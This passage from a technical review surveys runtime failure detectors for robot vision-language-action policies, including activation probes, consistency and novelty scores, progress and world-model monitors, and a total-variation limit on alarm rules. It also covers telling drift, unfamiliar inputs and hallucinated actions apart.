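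| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.665 / 0.624 | 0.607 / 0.604 | 0.823 / 0.775 | 0.852 / 0.834 |
| π0, simulated | 0.619 / 0.490 | 0.672 / 0.609 | 0.870 / 0.801 | 0.885 / 0.892 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.615 / 0.591 | 0.596 / 0.591 | 0.788 / 0.641 | 0.856 / 0.713 |
| π0.5, real cubes | not tested | not tested | 0.992 / 0.797 | 0.966 / 0.914 |
| π0.5, real kitchen | not tested | not tested | 0.784 / 0.878 | 0.968 / 0.972 |

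Hide-and-Seek did better than SAFE on unseen tasks in all five rows, and worse only on the seen cube tasks. The hardest case was π0.5 in simulation, where Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy fell from 0.856 on seen tasks to 0.713 on unseen ones. A nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.704 on the same unseen tasks, so the more elaborate training brought almost no benefit there. STAC and action-chunk entropy were at a disadvantage because they were not trained on failed episodes and used only ten samples per call.

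Hide-and-Seek takes about a millisecond per step and had a balanced accuracy of 0.843. A monitor based on a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, took 2.3 seconds per step and had a balanced accuracy of 0.712. This monitor flagged an episode as soon as the model classified one frame as a failure, which makes false alarms likely.

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) obtains labels for individual steps with less human work. It first computes a rough failure score from the disagreement between the policy's successive action chunks and the size of its movements, then trains a small network to predict this score from the policy's activations. A person marks the failing steps only in the episodes where the network is most uncertain, and further training on these labels corrects the network. During operation, the network needs only the activations, like SAFE.

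Ma and colleagues regard both unusually small movements, as when a robot freezes, and unusually large ones as suspicious. But the rough score is a weighted sum, so it can't rise in both cases, and the human labels have to correct the error.

Seligmann and colleagues use no failed episodes. Alongside ACC, they compute the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer activations and those on its fine-tuning data. The activations can also depend on the random noise behind each action, so the method uses the same noise every time to ensure that only changes in the observation affect the score. It computes the distance for each future step in the chunk and keeps the largest.

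Preparing the statistics took about an hour for one task and requires access to the fine-tuning data. The full validator, VLA-FAIL, raises an alarm if either the distance or ACC is too high. It added 1.3% to the time per call with π0.5 and 2.2% with X-VLA.

Combining the two scores did not improve overall accuracy. Averaged over the twelve real-world combinations, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.89 for ACC alone, 0.82 for the distance alone and 0.86 for the two together. The combined score helped on some tasks, such as one with a drawer, and detected failures earlier with X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus. Seligmann and colleagues prefer the combined score because it was among the best methods on nearly all tasks.

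At the post, fixing the noise prevents a random draw to the left or right from directly affecting the distance. The score can still rise later if the chosen route leads to views that are rare in the fine-tuning data. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek can learn that hesitation before a choice is harmless if their successful training episodes include such choices. If every successful episode passed on the left, a correct movement to the right might resemble a failure. Sentinel's vision-language model receives only the video, not the alternative routes the policy considered. In the video, a gripper moving past the post on either side is getting closer to the carton.

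## Why confident wrong actions within normal range are missed

Suppose a blue cup and a green cup stand 15 cm apart on a table, and the instruction is "pick up the blue cup". The training data contain many successful pickups of each. The robot reaches smoothly for the green cup, closes its gripper and lifts it. *Spa-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, classifies this error as "correct category, wrong instance" and counts it separately from a failed grasp.

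Each step moves the hand 2 cm, so it passes a range check with a 5 cm limit, and a collision check finds a clear path. The novelty score depends on the picture and perhaps the instruction, which are both ordinary and would be the same if the policy were about to reach for the blue cup. Later pictures show the hand close to a green cup, and such pictures are also common in the training data.

Seligmann and colleagues use a consistency score partly because some failures involve no obvious visual anomaly. But a confident reach for the wrong cup is also consistent. If successive chunks differ by 2 mm in a 10 cm movement, the action chunk consistency (ACC) score is about 0.02, much as it would be for the right cup. The entropy score also stays low, at 0 if all 32 sampled chunks end in the same cell, so neither score distinguishes this error from a success. If the policy had hesitated between the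 cups, the entropy would be higher and the validator might raise an alarm.

### A limit on every alarm rule

Better thresholds can't solve this problem if right and wrong actions produce the same scores. Let the signal be everything the validator uses, whether a single score or a whole video. P(x) is the probability that the signal has the value x when the action is right, and Q(x) is the probability of that value when the action is wrong. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

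TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance between P and Q is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It equals the amount by which Q exceeds P, added up over the values where Q is larger. Adding up the amount by which P exceeds Q over the remaining values gives the same total, because both distributions sum to 1.

An alarm rule selects a set A of signal values that trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate is then P(A), and the miss rate is 1 − Q(A). The difference Q(A) − P(A) is largest when A contains exactly the values where Q exceeds P, and it then equals TV. Therefore

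false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)] ≥ 1 − TV

A rule that sometimes decides at random can't do better, because its error rates are averages of those of fixed rules.

For example, suppose a score has three levels:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right actions | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong actions | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Here TV = ½ (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, so the false alarm and miss rates add up to at least 70%. If the operator holds false alarms to 5%, the validator misses at least 65% of wrong actions, and it can miss more. Raising an alarm at every high score gives 10% false alarms and 60% misses, which meets the 70% minimum exactly. The validator could cut false alarms to 5% by raising an alarm at a random half of the high scores, but it would then miss 80% of wrong actions.

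The limit comes from the signal, so a larger network that only transforms the same signal can't get past it. Doing so requires new information. Suppose people ask for the blue cup and the green cup equally often, and the policy grasps the wrong cup equally often for both requests. The colour of the grasped cup alone has a TV of 0, because half of the right grasps and half of the wrong ones are of the blue cup. The instruction alone also has a TV of 0. Together they have a TV of 1, since the colours match in every right grasp and differ in every wrong one.

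A validator can have good average results and still miss nearly all errors of this kind. Suppose 40% of a robot's failures produce exactly the same signals as its successes, and the other 60% are easy to recognize. If the validator raises false alarms on 5% of successes, it also flags 5% of the failures that produce the same signals. It misses the other 95%, which is 38% of all failures.

It is easier to show that a signal is informative than to show that it isn't. For any alarm rule, the share of wrong actions caught minus the false-alarm rate is at most TV. A large difference therefore proves that TV is at least that large, but a small one may only mean that the rule uses the signal poorly.

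### Movements that hardly depend on the instruction

The wrong-cup error does not appear to be rare. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. Such policies normally succeed more than 90% of the time on the original tasks. One instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and place it in a basket. The robot took a can of alphabet soup when it stood in place of the dressing, and closed its gripper on air when nothing stood there. When the instruction was changed to "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the robot followed nearly the same path and still grasped the dressing.

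Zhou and colleagues present these as illustrative cases and do not say how often each occurred. Their success rates support the explanation that the policies had memorized movements. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4 units.

The three cases differ in how hard they are to detect. After the failed grasp, the width of the closed gripper would show that it held nothing. A simple text check could reject "xxx". The hardest case is a sensible instruction for a different object in a familiar scene. If the policy repeats its memorized movement, the pictures and actions are the same as in a successful episode of the original task, so only a comparison with the instruction would reveal the error.

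Newer tests show some improvement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced the red apple that the robot was supposed to pack with a red block. Policies often grasped the block, but π0.5 rejected it in 85% of trials. This ability did not carry over to a cluttered desk, where the robot had to pick up rubbish but leave items such as computer mice and intact mugs.

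π0.5 also did badly in a test that chained several tasks together, reported in *APT* (2026). It failed all 20 trials, and none of the failures came from physical execution. In 12 trials it confused the tasks, for example by carrying out the wrong one or switching at the wrong time. In the other 8, the error concerned the object named in the instruction. The test was small and difficult, but a validator that checked only the physical quality of the movements could have missed every failure.

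Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined how instructions affect the internal computations of two policies, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded steps from ten LIBERO tasks, then restored the activations from the original instruction one layer at a time and measured how this changed the model's error in reproducing the demonstrated action. To save computing time, they estimated most of these effects from gradients and checked selected layers by replacing the activations.

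Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", or deleting the instruction had a large effect in both models. Naming an object that was not in the scene had much less effect. In GR00T, it had about as little effect as replacing a noun with a synonym. Language therefore influences these policies, but whether the named object is present seems to matter surprisingly little.

The evidence is firmer for GR00T, where the estimates and the exact replacements had a correlation of 0.95, than for π0.5, where the correlation was only 0.09. The experiments also used recorded data and always compared the result with the original demonstration. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that the experiments show that language influences the action, but do not show that the model interprets the language correctly.

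In π0.5, the overall pattern of activations changed little when the instruction named an absent object. A validator trained to read activations might still find a small but reliable difference, but one that measures only their general novelty could easily miss it.

### Repeated action chunks

*Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests an action check on deliberately inserted errors. The check uses a generative model, trained on expert demonstrations, that turns random noise into action chunks suited to the current camera picture. To score a proposed chunk, the check runs the model backwards, as FAIL-Detect does with observations. It raises an alarm if at most one of 500 expert chunks scored as high.

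The tests used three simulated tasks: steering between pillars, placing a can, and entering a code on a keypad. Each combination of task and type of change had 250 unaltered chunks and 250 altered ones. With a single backward step, the false-alarm rate was 0.3%.

| Change to the action chunk | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Random noise added | 100% |
| Whole movement scaled up or down | 93.1% |
| Constant offset in one dimension | 75.6% |
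| Previous chunk repeated | 34.4% |

Repeated chunks made up about 66% of all missed events according to the paper's appendix, or 69% according to its main text. Their low detection rate makes sense because a robot in the middle of a steady movement often has to continue in the same direction, so the repeated chunk is smooth and close to what an expert would do next.

For the same reason, many of the repeats may have been harmless. Sun and colleagues warn that their labels mark the chunks they altered, whether or not those chunks would have caused a failure. The check's 65.6% miss rate for repeated chunks therefore doesn't measure how often it misses chunks that would cause one.

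It also does not show the limit of the signal. The rates imply an average TV of at least 0.344 − 0.003, or about 0.34, but the true value may be higher. Using five backward steps instead of one raised the share of altered chunks caught, averaged over all four types, from 75.8% to 84.7%, with 0.5% false alarms. The five-step check used the same picture and action, so some of the original misses came from the cruder one-step score.

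More backward steps would not help detect a wrong goal, because the generative model never receives the goal. Its designers left the goal out so that the model would work with policies that represent goals in different ways. Its keypad demonstrations include presses of all nine buttons, so a smooth movement to the wrong button resembles a correct press of that button. Sun and colleagues note that a low score suggests consistency with expert data but does not mean the action is useful for the current task.

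### Whether novelty detectors ask the wrong question

Guérin and colleagues argue that a runtime validator should be judged by whether it rejects wrong outputs. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct. If a policy picks the wrong cup in a familiar picture of two cups, that picture is outside the policy's scope, but even a perfect novelty detector would accept it.

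Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that many of these detectors don't measure novelty. Feature-based methods measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and uncertainty-based methods measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its known labels to assign. Neither measurement establishes whether the input came from a different distribution.

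When an image classifier was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.537. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. In tests with 14 classifiers, uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

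Li and colleagues estimated how well any method could do with a given set of features by training a linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult dataset was more than 0.05 short of perfect for the largest model they tested. They call this gap irreducible. The idea resembles the total-variation limit, but a more flexible classifier might separate the same features better, so the gap is only an estimate of the unavoidable shortfall.

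Despite both objections, novelty still predicts some failures. Guérin and colleagues themselves accept that networks usually become less accurate as inputs move away from the training data. *Progress Probes P²* tested two measures of visual novelty on π0.5. On six simulated tasks, their AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.88 when scored by episode, but both fell to about 0.66 on tasks the monitors had not been trained on. On a real robot, the AUROCs averaged only 0.54 and 0.61 when scored by time step.

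Checking for novelty can help catch a failure that an unusual scene causes, or one that produces an unusual scene, such as a cup lying on the floor. A robot that neatly lifts the wrong cup produces no such scene.

### Comparing progress with elapsed time

A validator can also check whether the task is advancing as fast as it should. The monitor in *Progress Probes P²* estimates how much of the task remains from π0.5's activations. Its training data are successful demonstrations, in which the remaining share at step t of T is simply 1 − t/T. A linear formula learns to predict this number. During operation, the monitor computes

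score = estimated remaining share − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If μ is 100 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. If the estimate is 70%, the score is 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if this exceeds its threshold. A robot that is ahead of schedule never triggers an alarm.

On 600 simulated episodes, half of them failures, the monitor's AUROC was 0.909 by episode and 0.788 by time step. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 64% of failures by the end of the episode, but only 19% by halfway. One version of SAFE, which was also trained on failed episodes, caught 77% by the end and 8% by halfway.

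On 120 real-robot episodes, *Progress Probes P²* reports an average AUROC of 0.78 by time step, the highest of the methods compared. Its six published task results have a plain average of 0.72 and range from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is much worse than guessing. The suggested explanation is that spilled beans occupy a small part of the picture, so the activations may not change enough. That can't be the only reason, because the monitor reached 0.84 on the same pouring task when trained only on other tasks. With just 20 episodes per task, chance may also have played a part.

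The progress monitor estimates progress from the policy's activations, so it shares the policy's blind spots. If the activations wrongly represent the green cup as the target, estimated progress can rise at the expected rate until the robot lifts that cup. Comparing progress with elapsed time helps detect a robot that stalls or repeatedly fails to grasp, but not one that picks the wrong object at normal speed. The comparison can also cause false alarms when the robot succeeds more slowly than average.

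A separate model that receives the video and the instruction, as in Sentinel's progress check, could detect the mismatch between the request and the cup. It would make its own recognition errors, but not necessarily the same ones as the policy. It would also be slower. Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates progress, takes about 550 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 0.026 milliseconds for the linear formula.

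### Predicting what an action will do

Whether a picture shows a failure can depend on the action that came before it. An object resting on a table is normal before a grasp, but it suggests that the gripper missed if the last command was to lift the object, and success if the command was to put it down. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an action-conditioned world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the robot carries out a proposed action.

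The world model receives recent camera images and the next action chunk, and predicts features of the coming images rather than the images. It averages these features into a list of 1,408 numbers. A second network reads the sequence of predictions so far and outputs a failure score. It learns from successful and failed episodes labelled only by final outcome, and doesn't need access to the policy's activations.

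The table compares Foresight with the best of the other methods tested in each case, which included SAFE and FAIL-Detect.

| Simulated tasks | Average steps | Balanced accuracy: Foresight / best other | AUROC: Foresight / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.91 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.83 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.72 |

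Foresight's advantage is clearest on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of long household tasks. The gains are smaller in AUROC than in balanced accuracy, which depends on the threshold. For each method, Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold setting that gave the best cross-validated balanced accuracy, so all the balanced accuracies may be optimistic. On real robots, Foresight's AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 and was the highest in three of four settings.

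A detector trained on one policy's episodes did not always work for another. Training on π0.5 and testing on ACT, a simpler policy, gave an AUROC of 0.94, but the reverse gave 0.56, possibly because π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes, while ACT tends to fail after the first miss. For example, if π0.5 misses a toy lion, it may pick up a banana and then return for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT may flag this recovery as a failure.

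Foresight does not receive the instruction as input. Its world model can correctly predict that the hand will close around the green cup, but this prediction doesn't show whether the green cup was the one requested. The detector can learn the right cup from the outcomes if the robot always has to fetch the blue one, but if the requested cup varies between episodes, the same images and actions can be a success in one episode and a failure in another, and the total-variation limit applies in full.

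Giving the detector the instruction would remove this obstacle in principle, but the detector would still have to learn which object the words refer to. It also relies on camera images, so glare could cause errors in both the policy and the world model. Zhang and colleagues identify the time needed to compute the predictions as a problem for robots that have to react quickly.

### Measuring something else

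An independent sensor helps if it measures a property that distinguishes right actions from wrong ones. Suppose the blue cup weighs 300 g and the green one 340 g, and a sensor in the robot's wrist measures weight with normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 g. The mean readings for the two cups are 2 standard deviations apart. For two normal distributions with equal spread and means d standard deviations apart, the total variation distance (TV) is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, which is 0.68 here.

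With an alarm at 333 g, the validator has a 5% false alarm rate and misses about 36% of the wrong cups. Averaging four independent readings reduces the error to 10 g. With an alarm at 316 g, the false alarm rate is then still about 5%, but the miss rate drops to about 1%. The validator needs the instruction to determine the expected weight. It can raise the alarm only after the robot has lifted the cup, but it can still prevent the robot from handing the cup to someone.

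This check fails if the cups weigh the same, and 40 g of water in the blue cup would cause a false alarm. Other sensors may give no information about the error. A laser scanner that measures only distance can detect an obstacle hidden by glare, but it can't distinguish two cups that differ only in colour. An electronic tag reader could identify the cup, but its list of tags can become outdated.

A second camera can show a cup that is hidden from the first. But if both cameras feed the same image network, and that network gives two different cups nearly the same features, the validator is likely to confuse them as the policy did.

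## Telling drift, unfamiliar inputs and hallucinated actions apart

The best response to an alarm depends on what triggered it. If the carton robot is about to push its arm through a shelf upright, the validator should block the movement, whatever led to it. If one carton arrives in mirrored foil, the robot can slow down, leave the carton or ask for help, and nobody has to change the policy. But if the lamps have dimmed over the winter, the robot will keep asking for help until someone replaces the lamps or retrains the policy.

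Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, sort problems with out-of-distribution data by timescale. A delivery drone that suddenly can't rely on its obstacle detector should land or continue in a restricted mode. If unfamiliar conditions such as darkness last for a whole flight, the drone may need to adapt to them. Over months, its engineers can retrain its models on data from operation. Sinha and colleagues list several open questions, including how to distinguish persistent errors from sporadic ones, which may be tolerable.

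Drift alone has several remedies. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) considers four options at each yearly review: do nothing, recalibrate, retrain, or recalibrate and retrain. Recalibration uses recent outcomes to correct the model's probabilities but keeps its ranking of cases. Retraining fits the model again on the last three years of data, which can also change the ranking.

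The right remedy depends on what has changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines classifiers that can decline to answer. When requests outside a classifier's scope rose to 30% of the total, the precision of its answers fell to 75%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix restored precision to 94%, though the classifier then answered only 46% of requests. Reweighting can't help if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. In that case, fresh labels restored precision to 91% after a small change, but roughly halved the share of requests answered.

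In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a correct diagnosis helps. They gave a simulated four-legged robot faulty sensors and left its walking policy unchanged. Their method approximates the policy's actions as a regular gait plus a correction from each sensor. When the total correction is abnormal, the method attributes the fault to the sensor that contributes most to the abnormality. A repair program then either replaces that sensor's reading with its normal value for the current phase of the gait or subtracts an estimated bias.

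| Choice of sensor to repair | Episodes with successful walking (of 640) |
|---|---|
| No repair | 259 |
| Sensor with the most unusual readings | 248 |
| Sensor that contributes most to abnormal corrections | 429 |
| Sensor known to be faulty | 451 |

The repair program was the same each time, so the differences came from the diagnosis. Choosing the sensor with the most unusual readings did not help, because a fault in one sensor changes how the robot moves and can make other sensors' readings unusual too. The diagnoses in the table came from earlier episodes with the same fault. When the system had to detect, diagnose and repair the fault within one episode, the robot walked successfully in 382 episodes. That version raised no alarms in 64 fault-free episodes, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.7%. The main results cover one simulated robot, and Ziegler and colleagues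 chose some of the faults because their method did well on them in early tests.

### Reading three tests together

Engineers have long diagnosed machines from patterns of alarms. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) describes a method in which each fault has a signature, a list of ones and zeros that records which tests react to it. The fault is diagnosed by finding the signature that matches the current alarms, so two faults with the same signature can't be told apart. For example, *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) lists seven original tests for a car engine, and two of the eleven faults affect all seven. Five additional tests in the same table also react to both faults, so those tests don't separate the two either.

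A validator for a neural policy can run three tests in parallel. A feasibility test compares the proposed action with the state of the world, a novelty test compares the current input with the training data, and a stream test, such as CUSUM, checks for change across many inputs. Together, the tests can produce eight patterns of results. In the simplest case, a hallucinated action triggers only the feasibility test, an unfamiliar input triggers only the novelty test, and drift triggers only the stream test.

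| Feasibility | Novelty | Stream | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Nothing wrong, or an in-range wrong action | Execute |
| No alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Drift, still small in each input | Continue, check outcomes, recalibrate or retrain if they have worsened |
| No alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Single unfamiliar input | Slow down or ask for help |
| No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Large drift, or a run of unfamiliar inputs | Pause and inspect |
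| Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Hallucinated action on a familiar input | Block, then request a new action |
| Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Hallucinated action, perhaps due to drift | Block, check the sensors before retrying |
| Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Hallucinated action on an unfamiliar input | Block and ask for help |
| Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Hallucinated action under large drift or repeated unfamiliar inputs | Block and stop until someone has inspected the robot |

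The validator should act on a feasibility alarm immediately, since blocking a collision does not require knowing its cause. The other two tests help decide what to do next.

This procedure combines methods from separate studies, and no study appears to have tested all three together. The closest is *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025), which separates isolated outliers from drift in streams of numerical data but does not test proposed actions.

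### Three cases

The first case is the missing salad dressing in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where the robot closed its gripper on air. The rest of the scene was familiar, so a novelty test might not raise an alarm, and one missing bottle would not affect a stream test much. Closing a gripper on air is physically possible, so it need not violate the constraints in Soh and Lim's definition. The feasibility test could catch the error only if it also requires an object between the fingers. In that case, only the feasibility test would raise an alarm. The validator would block the grasp, and the robot could look for the bottle or report it missing.

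In the second case, a loose bracket lets the carton robot's camera turn by 0.1 degrees per day. The camera is 1.2 m from the cartons, so their apparent position shifts by about 2 mm per day. Each picture still resembles the training pictures, so the novelty test raises no alarm. The stream test adds up the small deviations and raises an alarm on, say, day 20. By day 30, the camera has turned by 3 degrees, and the policy aims its grasp 6 cm to the side of the carton, where the steel upright stands. A laser scanner on the robot's base detects the upright, so the feasibility test raises an alarm too.

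Both labels are right because the drift caused the hallucinated grasp. The validator has to block the grasp, and someone has to fix the camera, or the next attempt would miss by the same 6 cm. The feasibility test catches the grasp only because the laser scanner does not share the camera's error.

Drift can need different repairs depending on its cause. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that a policy also reaches for the wrong place if the robot's base, rather than the camera, has moved by a few centimetres. The arm's position in the picture isn't enough to tell which of the two moved, but the background is, because it shifts in the picture when the camera moves and stays put when only the base moves. If the camera moved, the image has to be corrected, and if the base moved, the robot's reported position and its movements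 do.

WACO estimates both shifts from one image with depth information. Under such shifts, it raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points in simulation and 36.7 points on a real arm, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. It also checks whether its diagnosis is physically feasible. A robot's base can't leave the floor, so WACO makes no correction if the estimated movement includes a height change of more than 2 cm or a tilt of more than 2 degrees. This check can detect that one of the two estimates has failed, but not which one.

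The third case is a delivery of 40 cartons in mirrored foil. Each picture triggers the novelty test, and after several cartons the stream test also raises an alarm. A camera that has turned far enough to make every picture unfamiliar produces the same pattern. According to the FDITOOLS guide, a combined pattern can identify two simultaneous faults only if no single fault produces it. Large drift triggers both tests by itself, so this pattern doesn't meet that condition.

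The order of the alarms can help identify the cause. A slowly turning camera triggers the stream test first, while the foil triggers the novelty test first. A sudden knock to the camera also triggers the novelty test first, so the robot can look at an ordinary carton to distinguish the knock from the foil. If the novelty score returns to normal, the foil is the likely cause, and if it stays high, the camera is.

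*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) calls this general problem "drift-anomaly ambiguity". While conditions are changing, recent data mix the old normal with the new, so an unusual reading may be an anomaly or an early example of the new normal. *Unsupervised Incremental Learning with Dual Concept Drift Detection for Identifying Anomalous Sequences* (2024) notes that labelled data do not remove the difficulty.

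Errors in the individual tests also make the combined diagnosis less reliable. In the loose-camera case, suppose the feasibility test catches 90% of such grasps, the stream test has an 80% chance of having detected the drift, and the novelty test raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, all three tests are correct in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 68%, of cases. In another 17%, only the feasibility test raises an alarm. The validator still blocks the grasp, but the robot may try again without anyone checking the camera.

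### Scoring a validator that names causes

A validator that names causes can make more kinds of error than one that only raises an alarm. A confusion matrix counts them all, with a row for each true cause and a column for each answer. It needs a "nothing wrong" row to include false alarms. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| True cause | Answer: nothing wrong | Answer: drift | Answer: unfamiliar input | Answer: hallucinated action | Total |
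|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 846 | 18 | 27 | 9 | 900 |
| Drift | 10 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| Unfamiliar input | 8 | 4 | 28 | 0 | 40 |
| Hallucinated action | 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 20 |

The false-alarm rate is 54 of 900, or 6%, and the miss rate is 20 of 100, or 20%. Of the 80 bad cases that triggered an alarm, the validator classified 68 correctly, or 85%. The overall accuracy of 91.4% is hardly informative, because a validator that always reported "nothing wrong" would score 90%.

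Macro-F1 gives rare causes the same weight as common ones. For each cause, the F1 score combines precision (the share of the answers naming that cause that are correct) with recall (the share of its true cases that the validator names):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three causes. For drift, precision is 24/46, or 52%, recall is 24/40, or 60%, and F1 is 0.56. The F1 scores for unfamiliar inputs and hallucinated actions are 0.54 and 0.71, so macro-F1 is 0.60.

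Suppose a study tests the same validator only on the 100 bad cases. The 18 false reports of drift disappear, so precision for drift rises to 24/28, or 86%, and macro-F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.78.

Balanced accuracy is the average recall over all rows, here 76%. It also gives rare causes the same weight as common ones, but it ignores precision. A case with two causes, such as the loose camera, doesn't fit in any single row. An evaluator can add a row and a column for the combination, or score each cause separately as present or absent.

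### Tests with known causes

In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) created a dataset for finding the source of a problem. They took demonstrations of household tasks from ALFRED, a simulated benchmark, and inserted one disturbance into each of 1,918 records. They call all the disturbances drift, though many are sudden.

| Kind of drift | Affected layer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World | State | An object moves to another place |
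| Perception | Observation | The robot misidentifies an object or perceives one that does not exist |
| Policy | Decision | The robot repeats an action in a loop |
| Constraint | Rules | A new rule forbids opening the fridge |
| Human override | Control | A person takes over for three to eight steps |

One field in the original records revealed when the disturbance began. The field listed changes in the state of the world, and the program that inserted the disturbance filled it in from that moment on, so a model could find the start by looking for the first entry. When Zuniga and colleagues blanked the field, the average error in a model's estimate of the start rose from 0.06 to 8.4 steps. Macro-F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.71 for the affected layer, and from 0.65 to 0.41 for the mechanism, a finer division into ten types.

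In a comparison of six models without the leak, macro-F1 was typically near 0.70 for the layer and 0.49 for the mechanism, compared with about 0.20 and 0.10 for random guessing. Most layer errors confused state with observation, so the models often failed to distinguish an object that had moved from one the robot had perceived wrongly. This matters because a moved object calls for a new plan, while a perception error may call for a repair.

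The scores for layer and mechanism cover only the 289 test records that contained a disturbance. They exclude the test set's 150 undisturbed records, so they don't measure false alarms. They also exclude harmless drift, because the program kept a disturbance only if it visibly affected what happened next.

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) included normal inputs but scored them separately. Its system averages the numbers that the policy OpenVLA uses to represent the first picture and the instruction. From these averages, one classifier decides whether the input is unfamiliar, and a second names the kind of change: background, camera, instruction, light, image noise, object layout or the robot's starting position. The data came from ten simulated tasks, and each test used a task absent from training.

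The first classifier flagged 84.6% of 1,400 altered inputs and 6.2% of 500 normal ones. The second named the right kind of change for 91% of the altered inputs, with a macro-F1 of 0.91. But both figures include inputs that the first classifier had missed. For example, the second classifier correctly named all 200 changed instructions, but the first had flagged only 170 of them. Across all seven kinds of change, the published rates imply that the two classifiers together flagged and correctly named 76% to 83% of altered inputs. In a full confusion matrix, the 31 false alarms on normal inputs would also count as false positives for the seven kinds.

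The second classifier has to choose one of the seven kinds, even for a change unlike any in its training data. It also receives only the start of an episode, so it can't distinguish a camera that has been turning for a month from one that someone has just knocked.

Identifying the kind of change was not enough to predict whether the robot would fail. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% for a new object layout to 77.5% for a moved camera, and the robot sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed under every kind of change. In a monitor based on the robot's first 60 actions, adding the predicted kind of change raised the AUROC for failure only from 0.775 to 0.790. Adding OpenVLA's activations during the episode raised it to 0.850.

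### How a task fails and why

VLA-TuG, a probe by Podolinsky and colleagues, predicts how a robot is about to fail. It uses the averaged activations of π0.5 or GR00T N1.7 to compute a failure score and a probability for each of ten failure modes, including a failed grasp, a wrong object, a wrong destination, a dropped object and a lack of progress. Gemini, a language model, labelled the failure mode and the time of onset from videos.

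For failed episodes, the probe trains only on the steps up to the onset of failure. Later steps may show a cup already on the floor, and a probe trained on them could learn to recognize past failures instead of predicting future ones. Podolinsky and colleagues compared this method with training on every step of a failed episode, as SAFE does. They averaged the early detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On simulated tasks that required a skill absent from training, the average was 39% when the probe trained only up to the onset and 22% when it trained on every step. On new tasks that could involve familiar skills, the averages were 40% and 38%. A separate procedure sets the alarm threshold to limit both false alarms and failures without a timely alarm.

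Naming the failure mode was harder. After merging the rarest modes, Podolinsky and colleagues had seven classes, so always naming the most common one gives a balanced accuracy of 14.3%. On new tasks in the mildest test, the probe's balanced accuracy at its first alarm was 25.5%. The right mode was among its top three answers 59.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the baseline. For tasks that required a new skill, the accuracy of its first answer was only 20.3%. These figures exclude successful episodes and failures without an alarm, so they don't show how often the probe names a failure mode when nothing is wrong.

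An early alarm seems to make the failure mode harder to name. On the new-skill tasks, the version trained on every step named the mode correctly at its first alarm more often (27.0%) than the version trained on earlier steps. When both predicted at the true onset instead, the version trained on earlier steps did better, at 30.0% compared with 27.4%. It may do worse at its own alarms because they come before the failure mode is clear.

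Knowing the failure mode can help in choosing an immediate correction. In one demonstration, a robot was about to miss a toy mushroom. When the probe raised an alarm, the system paused the policy and moved the gripper towards the mushroom. The policy then completed the grasp.

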